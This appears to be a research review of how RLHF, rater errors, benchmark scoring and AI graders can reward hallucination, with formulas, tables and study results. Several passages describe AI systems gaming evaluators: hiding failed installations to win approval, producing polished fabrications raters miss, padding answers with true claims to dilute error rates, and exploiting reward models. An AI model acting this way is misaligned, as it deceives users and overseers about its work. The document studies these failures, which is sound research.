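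Overjustification arises in a second example, in which an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as skipping the task. The agent can prove that it succeeded by printing a long report, which the user would rather not read. A distrustful user trains the agent to print the report, while a trusting one trains it to skip the installation. If installation succeeds 80% of the time and the report lowers the user's reward by 1, the agent switches from reporting to skipping when the user believes a silent log has a 60% chance of meaning success. No level of trust leads to the quiet installation that the user wants, because it looks no better than skipping when it works and worse when it fails. The counterpart in a chatbot might be an answer padded with citations and working that only a rater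 would want.

Inflation depends on the human having mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves. If the user in the CUDA example knew that the agent always hid its failures, they would read every silent log as a failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent value equals true value on average if the human knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. Actual raters fall far short of this, and a system's good record may make them trust it so much that it gets better ratings by hiding failures.

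A rater who reads a fabricated citation can see the whole text, unlike a rater who is not shown an error message. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to people who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too advanced for them. In this version, people score an answer on the features they believe it has, including correctness. The paper cites an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

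None of this requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues count a behaviour as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs and gets a higher score as a result, whatever goes on inside the system. In the three-answer example, training only multiplies probabilities, and the model doesn't need to represent the raters.

The theorem does not imply that RLHF usually goes wrong, because the behaviour that looks best may also be best, even when people overestimate it. The theorem assumes that people weigh expected values consistently. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but optimistic, because they expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad as those the theorem describes.

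### What the argument assumes

For training to reward errors that people miss, the model must be able to produce convincing falsehoods. Training multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Very rare answers may also matter little. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that if rewards are wrong only for answers that start out sufficiently improbable, a training run of a given length ends almost where it would have with correct rewards. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and a noise-free training signal. Current chatbots can easily produce a convincing invented citation, but a falsehood that survives expert scrutiny is harder to produce.

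The effect also requires the starting model to vary in the kind of answer it gives. The factor p(1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' rule is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind. A model that reliably cites the right case has few fabrications for training to amplify, so the argument applies mainly to questions near the limit of the model's knowledge. A stronger model may produce more convincing fabrications, but on fewer questions.

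For the detection rate to fall, raters' misses must depend on features of the answer, such as its fluency or format. If raters in the example caught 66% of fabrications of either kind, training would raise fabrication only from 50% to 55%, and the detection rate would stay at 66%. The drop to 34% comes entirely from the difference between the 90% and 30% detection rates for the two kinds. Adding more raters does not help if the same citation convinces all of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly finds that averaging several AI graders leaves their shared errors open to exploitation when those errors depend on the answer. An error that shifts the score of every answer to a prompt equally is harmless, because it does not affect which answer scores highest.

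An error that raters systematically miss can still be harmless if the answer containing it receives less reward than the model's average. Shang and colleagues show that training generally does not make such answers more likely. In the example, raters wrongly approve one clumsy fabrication in ten, yet clumsy fabrication still declines.

Finally, the view requires that no other signal oppose the raters' mistakes. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does so only indirectly. Polished fabrication rises to 71% with β = 0.2 and to 29% with β = 1, but a larger β also holds back the improvements that raters correctly reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not correct the reward.

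A direct penalty on fabrication would work better. Applying a formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy to the example shows that subtracting 0.23 from the reward of every fabrication would keep the total at 50%. But 93% of fabrications would still be polished, so raters would still catch only 34% of all fabrications. The developer would also need a way to recognise the fabrications that raters miss. This is harder than detecting sycophancy, because the detector has to establish whether an answer is true, not just whether it agrees with the user.

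## The view that human feedback still works well enough

Raters can miss many hallucinations and still produce useful training data, because developers pool thousands of their comparisons. Hallucination rates have also fallen since 2022. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that hallucinations persist because developers compete on tests that reward guessing, a cause that has little to do with raters.

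### Random mistakes

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. Actual raters make the same judgment but flip it by mistake with probability η (the Greek letter eta), whichever answer they favour. A then wins if raters favour it and don't flip, or if they favour B and do:

observed preference for A = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

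observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

If the error rate η is below one half, the majority still favours the right answer, but mistakes shrink its lead to 1 − 2η times what it would be without them. Random variation in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so establishing the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons.

| Choices flipped at random (η) | Wins for an answer that careful raters prefer 80% of the time | Comparisons needed, relative to no mistakes |
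|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |

The last column is most accurate when careful raters are nearly split. The multiples are higher for pairs on which they mostly agree, but those pairs need few comparisons anyway.

The inattentive raters in the first section, who chose at random whenever they missed a wrong date, fit this formula. Their η is 0.3 if they detect 40% of errors and 0.1 if they detect 80%. If detection falls from 80% to 40%, a developer therefore needs four times as many comparisons between answers that differ in accuracy. Such pairs are also about an eighth as common when the model's error rate is 2% as when it is 20%, so the two changes together raise the total number of comparisons needed roughly 33-fold. Collecting that much data is expensive, but it can make up for the lower detection rate.

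Researchers have tested how well reward models tolerate wrong labels by swapping labels on purpose. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, and stayed competitive with one trained on clean labels. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, close to chance. Noise hurt performance more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety.

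*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from the AI developer Anthropic. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one, while ranking accuracy held up better. The formula predicts this pattern. Less reassuringly, when half of the labels were swapped, which left them with no information, the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores instead of scoring at random.

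Real data may be noisy enough for this to matter. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If all those labels were random flips, a developer would need about 21 times as many comparisons as with perfect labels. Raters also disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, according to the paper, so η is probably highest on the questions where hallucinations are hardest to judge.

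The argument fails when mistakes favour one kind of answer. Suppose careful raters would prefer an accurate answer to a smoother, false one 60% of the time, but actual raters wrongly choose the smoother answer in 30% of those cases and never make the opposite mistake. The accurate answer then wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons, so the majority favours the false answer even though only 18% of all choices are mistaken. If raters instead made random mistakes in 30% of all choices, the accurate answer would still win 54% of comparisons.

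In general, if raters wrongly abandon the accurate answer with probability a and the false one with probability b, and a + b is below one, the accurate answer keeps its majority only when

p > (½ − b)/(1 − a − b)

This threshold is 50% when the rates are equal, as before, and 71% in the example. Collecting more comparisons makes the problem worse, because the reward model learns the wrong ranking with more confidence. The label-swapping experiments do not address this problem, because they swapped labels at random, while the raters in the previous section made systematic mistakes.

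### What a second answer adds

A rater who does not know when a treaty was signed may accept 1871 without checking it. If a second answer gives 1874, at least one of the two must be wrong. The rater still doesn't know which, but now has a specific claim to look up. This also weakens the prevalence effect, because the conflict proves that the pair contains an error, however rare errors are in general.

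Comparing two of a model's answers to the same question is much better at exposing guesses than consistent errors. Suppose a model gives the right date 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong dates, each 10% of the time. A second answer will then differ from a wrong first answer 90% of the time. If the model always gives the same wrong date when it errs, that figure drops to 60%. If it has picked up a common misconception and repeats it 95% of the time, the figure drops to 5%.

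*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, tested how informative such conflicts are. Each of four models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent and gave no answer if they were not. The wrong-answer figures below are each model's accuracy minus its score under scoring that deducts one point per error.

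| Model | Correct, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Correct, after check | Wrong, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors made by the first three models and a third of Claude's, but it also lost some correct answers. A model compared the answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a hurried rater would notice the same conflicts. In most of the remaining errors, the two answers agreed, so a rater would have no conflict to notice.

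### Hallucination rates since InstructGPT

In 2022, InstructGPT still made up information in 21% of answers based on a supplied text, about half GPT-3's rate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) say that RLHF and related methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many raters would recognise such falsehoods.

OpenAI's figures for recent models are much lower, but they come from different questions. The news site Aigazine reports them, citing the GPT-5.2 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers.

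| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is also small enough that people checking less carefully could cancel it. If people missed 60% of the major errors in GPT-5's answers and 76% of those in GPT-5.2's, just as many would go unnoticed as before.

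OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement in tests on ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use.

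This test supports the case for human feedback because it shows that users still find errors that OpenAI can measure and work on. But it includes only conversations in which somebody noticed a mistake, so a model could improve on it while making just as many errors that nobody flags.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces parts of the model's system card, gives Anthropic's test results. Mythos answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. The other 29.8% includes questions it declined to answer, so that figure is not its hallucination rate. On questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Mythos gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the models compared.

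The SimpleQA experiment in *Nature* covers several developers' models, although it isn't fully independent, since OpenAI hosts its code. The researchers ran it in February 2026 at default settings, with no search step. Its error rates of 28% to 47% are far higher than OpenAI's 0.8%, but SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years in which a Mexican politician was vice president, and counts whole answers. The OpenAI figure is a share of individual claims, most of which would be much easier to get right.

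These falls cannot be credited to human feedback alone, because developers have also built larger models, added search, trained models to reason before they answer and brought in AI graders. In a small example of what reasoning can do, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

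Some evidence about reviewers is also encouraging. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The drafts often omitted important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. Unlike most raters, they had their own notes to compare with the drafts.

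### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before any rater sees its answers. They prove that this stage produces errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of possible true statements, then

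error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The ratio V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and a model can't work it out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

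OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, points out that a model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". The second step explains why models so often answer anyway. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is correct with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining unless p is zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

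Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Guessing earns

p − L(1 − p)

on average, which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues propose that established tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions. The penalty is 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. When the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more does better under lenient scoring, and one that abstains more does better under strict scoring. Stating it lets a single model adjust and do best under both.

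Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers out of 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

The ranking of two small OpenAI models depends on how errors are scored. On SimpleQA, the *Nature* paper reports that o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while the newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. The two models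 could answer about the same number of questions correctly, so nearly all of GPT-5-mini's advantage came from declining to guess.

### Objections to the account

Tests may reward guessing without being the main reason that models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering rather than abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. The comparison of the two small models partly separates them, because the models have roughly equal ability. It does not show which part of OpenAI's training taught GPT-5-mini to decline.

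Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account altogether. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They say a transformer continues text according to statistical associations and has no internal representation of what it does and does not know. In their view, it could learn to produce the words "I don't know" but not when to produce them. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those that fail, and they report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

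That remedy works only where a suitable database already exists. The results for GPT-5-mini are evidence against the stronger claim that a model cannot tell when to abstain. If it had declined questions at random, it would have kept about 37% of both its right and wrong answers. It actually kept 73% of the right ones and 27% of the wrong ones. The model may simply be responding to how obscure a question looks, but that is still useful for deciding when to abstain.

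A more practical objection is that customers would leave. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. The article gives no data for this prediction, and the right threshold for answering surely differs between trivia and prescriptions. Still, a developer that expects to lose users has a reason to keep rewarding confident answers even if every benchmark changes. The *Nature* paper concedes a related point, that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

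### Does stating the penalty work?

The four large models in the *Nature* experiment were also told how they would be scored. They abstained more as the threshold rose, and when the penalty was one point per error, stating the rule raised their scores by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

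Smaller models barely responded to changes in the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 training checkpoints of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold should also have increased abstention, but with that instruction in place, going from 50% to 90% lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The jump to 91% on its own would have given the false impression that the models understood the penalty.

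Moon then made the task easier by giving the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The threshold still had little effect on their answers. Training one of the models on examples with different thresholds did not make it follow new thresholds consistently. Applying the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of its confidence, gave more control. However, a correction fitted to one set of questions worked poorly on another set at the 75% threshold.

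*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. A test that states the rule in the prompt also measures something different from everyday behaviour. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore leaves the rule out of the prompt when it scores commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents, so that the results reflect how the products behave as sold. It deducts four points per error, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%.

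### How much still depends on raters

Raters can give models the same incentive to guess that tests do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes reward models among the things that penalise abstention and reward guessing. It is unclear how much it would help if raters were more attentive.

Suppose raters approve every correct answer, miss a share m of the wrong ones and approve those too, and approve a share a of honest admissions of ignorance. A guess that is correct with probability p then wins approval with probability p + (1 − p)m. Guessing pays whenever this exceeds a, or

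p > (a − m)/(1 − m)

| Wrong answers that raters miss | Guessing pays above this confidence if raters approve 30% of admissions | Approval of admissions needed for a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 75% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 60% | any | 90% |

Even if raters caught every error, their ratings would still reward the model for answering when it is only 31% sure, because raters dislike admissions of ignorance. A developer could reduce this guessing more by telling raters to score those admissions higher, and could offset a higher miss rate by raising those scores further. But the developer has to know the miss rate to choose the right score. The table also assumes that raters miss all kinds of error equally often, and the previous section showed what can happen when they don't.

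Benchmarks with answer keys avoid most of this problem because they don't rely on a person noticing the error. But many use AI graders to compare a model's answer with the key, and the *Nature* paper cites evidence that these graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a biography, often have no key.

Better scoring also does little about errors a model makes with high confidence. A model that is 95% confident in a false date will still give that date at any of the confidence thresholds Kalai and colleagues suggest. Training can correct the date only if a rater, or a program with access to the right answer, marks it as false.

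## The view that automatic checks should take over from human ones

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that the reward model in RLHF is "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it scores answers by how much raters would like them, and that a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit it. He wanted an objective reward, like winning a game, but asked how anyone would compute one for a summary, a joke or a Java program rewritten in Python.

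With such a reward, training would no longer have to rely mainly on raters to catch false statements. A program that compares an answer with a key applies the same test however rare errors are, and it scores a polished wrong answer no higher than a clumsy one. Automatic checks could therefore address both earlier objections to human feedback, that people stop looking for errors and that training rewards the errors they miss. How far they can do so depends on which statements a program, or another model, can check reliably.

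Developers have adopted such checks unevenly. Most work on training models to reason uses mathematics and code, where answers can be checked easily and accurately, according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta. For general instructions, developers have traditionally relied on human preferences. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a penalty for false claims during training, and OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to measure errors in its GPT-5 models. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the feedback still comes from people, and Lambert also describes this as unknown.

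### Answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes without human judgment. For a math problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding task, it runs tests on the model's code. A program could also check much of Karpathy's last example by running the Java and Python versions of the code on the same inputs.

Developers often turn these scores into training with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

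advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

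Success in mathematics does not carry over to facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models not trained to reason, using six sets of questions requiring long factual answers. Searches supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factuality, but they did not test this explanation. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) discusses the related worry that hallucinations from models trained by reinforcement learning can be hard to verify.

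### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A program can check a biography, which has no single right answer, by breaking it into claims and checking each one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do this with a tool called VeriScore. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer, the tool runs Google searches for evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. The original tool took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made the tool fast enough to score answers during training.

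Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search supports. W is 1 if an AI grader prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and general quality count. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

By itself, the first term encourages caution. If a new claim has a chance q of passing the check, adding it changes the term from F/(T + 1) to (F + q)/(T + 2) on average, which is an increase only when q is greater than F/(T + 1). A model whose answers score 0.8 on this term therefore scores higher by omitting any claim with less than an 80% chance of passing. The second term rewards detail, but a model can increase it with facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many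 correct facts about immigration law.

Meta's researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with several versions of the reward. These are averages over the six test sets:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
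| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The AI grader gave its lowest rating to the version with the best factual scores. For their main model, the researchers set λ to zero and kept the preference term. This model made half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, so the gain did not come simply from saying less. The main results measure detail but not how often the model declined to answer.

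Search errors affect what a model learns from such a reward. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a fact about a village doctor, but the search finds evidence for only 60% of true claims this obscure. The claim then has a 54% chance of counting as supported, and a model with a score of 0.68 would do better to leave it out. Training would therefore make the model's answers less informative about subjects with little coverage on the web.

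In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a model a reward of 1 if a grader finds no conflict between its answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. A true claim isn't penalized when the search finds no support for it, but a fabrication also passes if none of the documents contradicts it. In tests on the open model Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, yet the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

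On short questions, where admitting ignorance also earned a score of 1, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it still answered rose from 22% to only 40%.

Baichuan-M3's developers point out another loophole: if the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by surrounding one wrong dose with many harmless true claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one has an error rate of 10%. Rewording the true claims until there are nineteen of them cuts that rate to 5%. The developers therefore group claims that mean the same thing and score one claim from each group. They also make the strength of the penalty depend on how well the answer does its medical task.

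### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests deduct points for wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, build the same idea into training. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. As with a one-point penalty in a test, guessing pays only above 50% confidence. If "I don't know" earns a instead of 0, guessing pays when

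p > (1 + a)/2

The researchers, mostly at Meta, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and gave it retrieved documents. They also varied a. Some of the percentages below follow from the others by subtraction.

| Training | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | – | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
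| "I don't know" earns −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| "I don't know" earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| "I don't know" earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| "I don't know" earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training on correctness alone nearly eliminated admissions of ignorance. Giving these admissions a reward of 0 instead of −1 halved the errors and lowered accuracy by less than four points. Raising the reward to 0.5 reduced errors by another 3.6 points but also reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong. The RLHF row comes from the researchers' own version of the method, so it is weak evidence of what a large developer's raters could achieve.

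*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of this kind can make a model stop answering. On a hard question, all the sampled answers may be either wrong or "I don't know". The "I don't know" answers then score above the group's average, so training makes them more common. Once every answer in the group is "I don't know", all the advantages are zero and learning stops, even if the model could have found the answer with more practice. Wei and colleagues' model did not collapse this way, since it still answered three quarters of the CRAG questions. *CalibraRL* (2026) addresses the problem by adjusting the reward for "I don't know" according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed.

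All these methods need questions with known answers, at least during training. The two bottlenecks for verifiable rewards, according to *MARCH* (2026), are the shortage of expert answers in specialised fields and the limited reasoning ability of the models that do the checking.

### Graders that follow a written standard

When there is no answer key, developers can give an AI grader written instructions. These may be general principles, such as preferring the clearer and more complete answer, or a rubric that lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain.

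An AI grader that applies general principles can share human raters' weakness of rewarding detail more than truth, in which case replacing the raters does not help. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B against an AI grader that scored overall quality from 0 to 10, and the rate of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. When they corrected a factual error in a sample answer, the grader raised the answer's score by only 0.1.

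Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, a paper from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, use rubrics to counter the opposite fault, answers that are safe but thin. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that an answer to a question should cover, and a third model merges the lists. A grader then labels every sentence of the trained model's answer as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in no need of support, and every point in the rubric as covered or missing. The combined reward is

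0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

G is 1 only if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence. C measures coverage of the rubric from 0 to 1, with required points counting for most of it, and W again rewards answers that a grader prefers to the original model's. The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests, show how strongly the choice of reward shapes the answers:

| Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
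|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Adapted from Meta's | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage by about a quarter. Early in training, another model raised its reward by giving shorter and shorter answers, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The model trained only on the rubric covered the most points but had the fewest fully supported answers. A grader can discourage a model from inventing details but can't supply missing facts, and on a test that asked for biographies without any source text, almost no answer was fully supported under any of the rewards.

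### How often graders agree with careful people

Wang and colleagues and Meta both use language models as graders, so their results are only as good as those graders. Several papers from 2026 compare such graders with people. *Averaging Bias* covers sentences from summaries, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* claims from AI search answers, and *Beyond Case Law* legal answers. *Beyond Majority Vote*, by Cecil and Freedman, covers medical answers from chatbots.

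| Material | People compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences | One annotator with the source text | 86–90% (best grader) |
| Claims from AI search | Two annotators, separately | 80–95% (three graders) |
| Legal answers | Two researchers with the official answer | 88% |
| Disputed medical passages | Medical experts | 72% |
| Disputed medical passages | Fact-checkers | 77% |

The choice of grader matters. On some of the summaries, the weakest grader in *Averaging Bias* disagreed with the annotator on 28.6% of sentences.

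Overall agreement also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a grader makes. In the legal test, where the official answer was available, the grader passed only about 3% of the answers that people judged wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they judged right. Some of the rejected answers were correct but not specific enough. This bias is useful for catching hallucinations, but training a model on the grader's judgments would also penalize good answers.

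Automatic graders may do worse on text written by models, which is the text they would have to check for hallucinations. *BenGER* (2026) tested automatic grading on solutions to German legal problems. The correlation between the grader's and people's scores for a correct result was 0.76 when a person had written the solution and 0.62 when a model had. A grader that seems good enough to replace a human reviewer when tested on human writing might therefore fail on a chatbot's answers.

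Cecil and Freedman's medical study used real chatbot answers and had no answer key. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked errors in each section of the answers, and then GPT-5 did the same. The researchers sent 834 sections to medical experts and to fact-checkers, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

GPT-5 flagged 75% of the sections the medical experts considered wrong and 82% of those the fact-checkers did. It agreed with the fact-checkers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the medical experts did (73%). The first annotators did much worse. In 70% of cases, an annotator had seen no error where the medical expert saw one.

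These numbers overstate how well GPT-5 did as a grader. Nearly half of the sections were in the pool because GPT-5 alone had flagged them, so the annotators had by definition missed any errors there. Most errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators missed never reached the experts. The experts also found errors in 84% of the pool, so a grader that flagged sections at random, as often as GPT-5 did, would have agreed with them 64% of the time, not far below GPT-5's 72%. Still, GPT-5 found many real errors that the annotators had missed, which is the main point that supporters of automatic checks have to establish.

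### Errors that several graders share

Developers can use several graders to catch one grader's mistakes, but this works less well if the graders tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

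If two graders have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then when one is wrong, the other is wrong with probability

p + ρ(1 − p)

If each grader errs 8% of the time and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.56, a second grader will err on about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By the standard formula Hossain and colleagues use, n correlated graders are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so three graders are equivalent to about 1.4. Choosing graders from different companies did not reduce the correlation. Among the leading models Hossain and colleagues tested, it averaged 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini.

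The errors of leading models and small open ones were only weakly correlated (0.07), but adding the small models to the panel did not make its majority vote more accurate than the three best graders. These results concern preferences between answers, which may not depend on facts. They also measure errors that graders share with one another, whereas training suffers most when the grader shares the errors of the model it grades. Such shared errors are likely because different companies' models are similar. If both models have learned the same misconception, the grader will approve it every time, and training will reinforce it just as it reinforces errors that raters miss.

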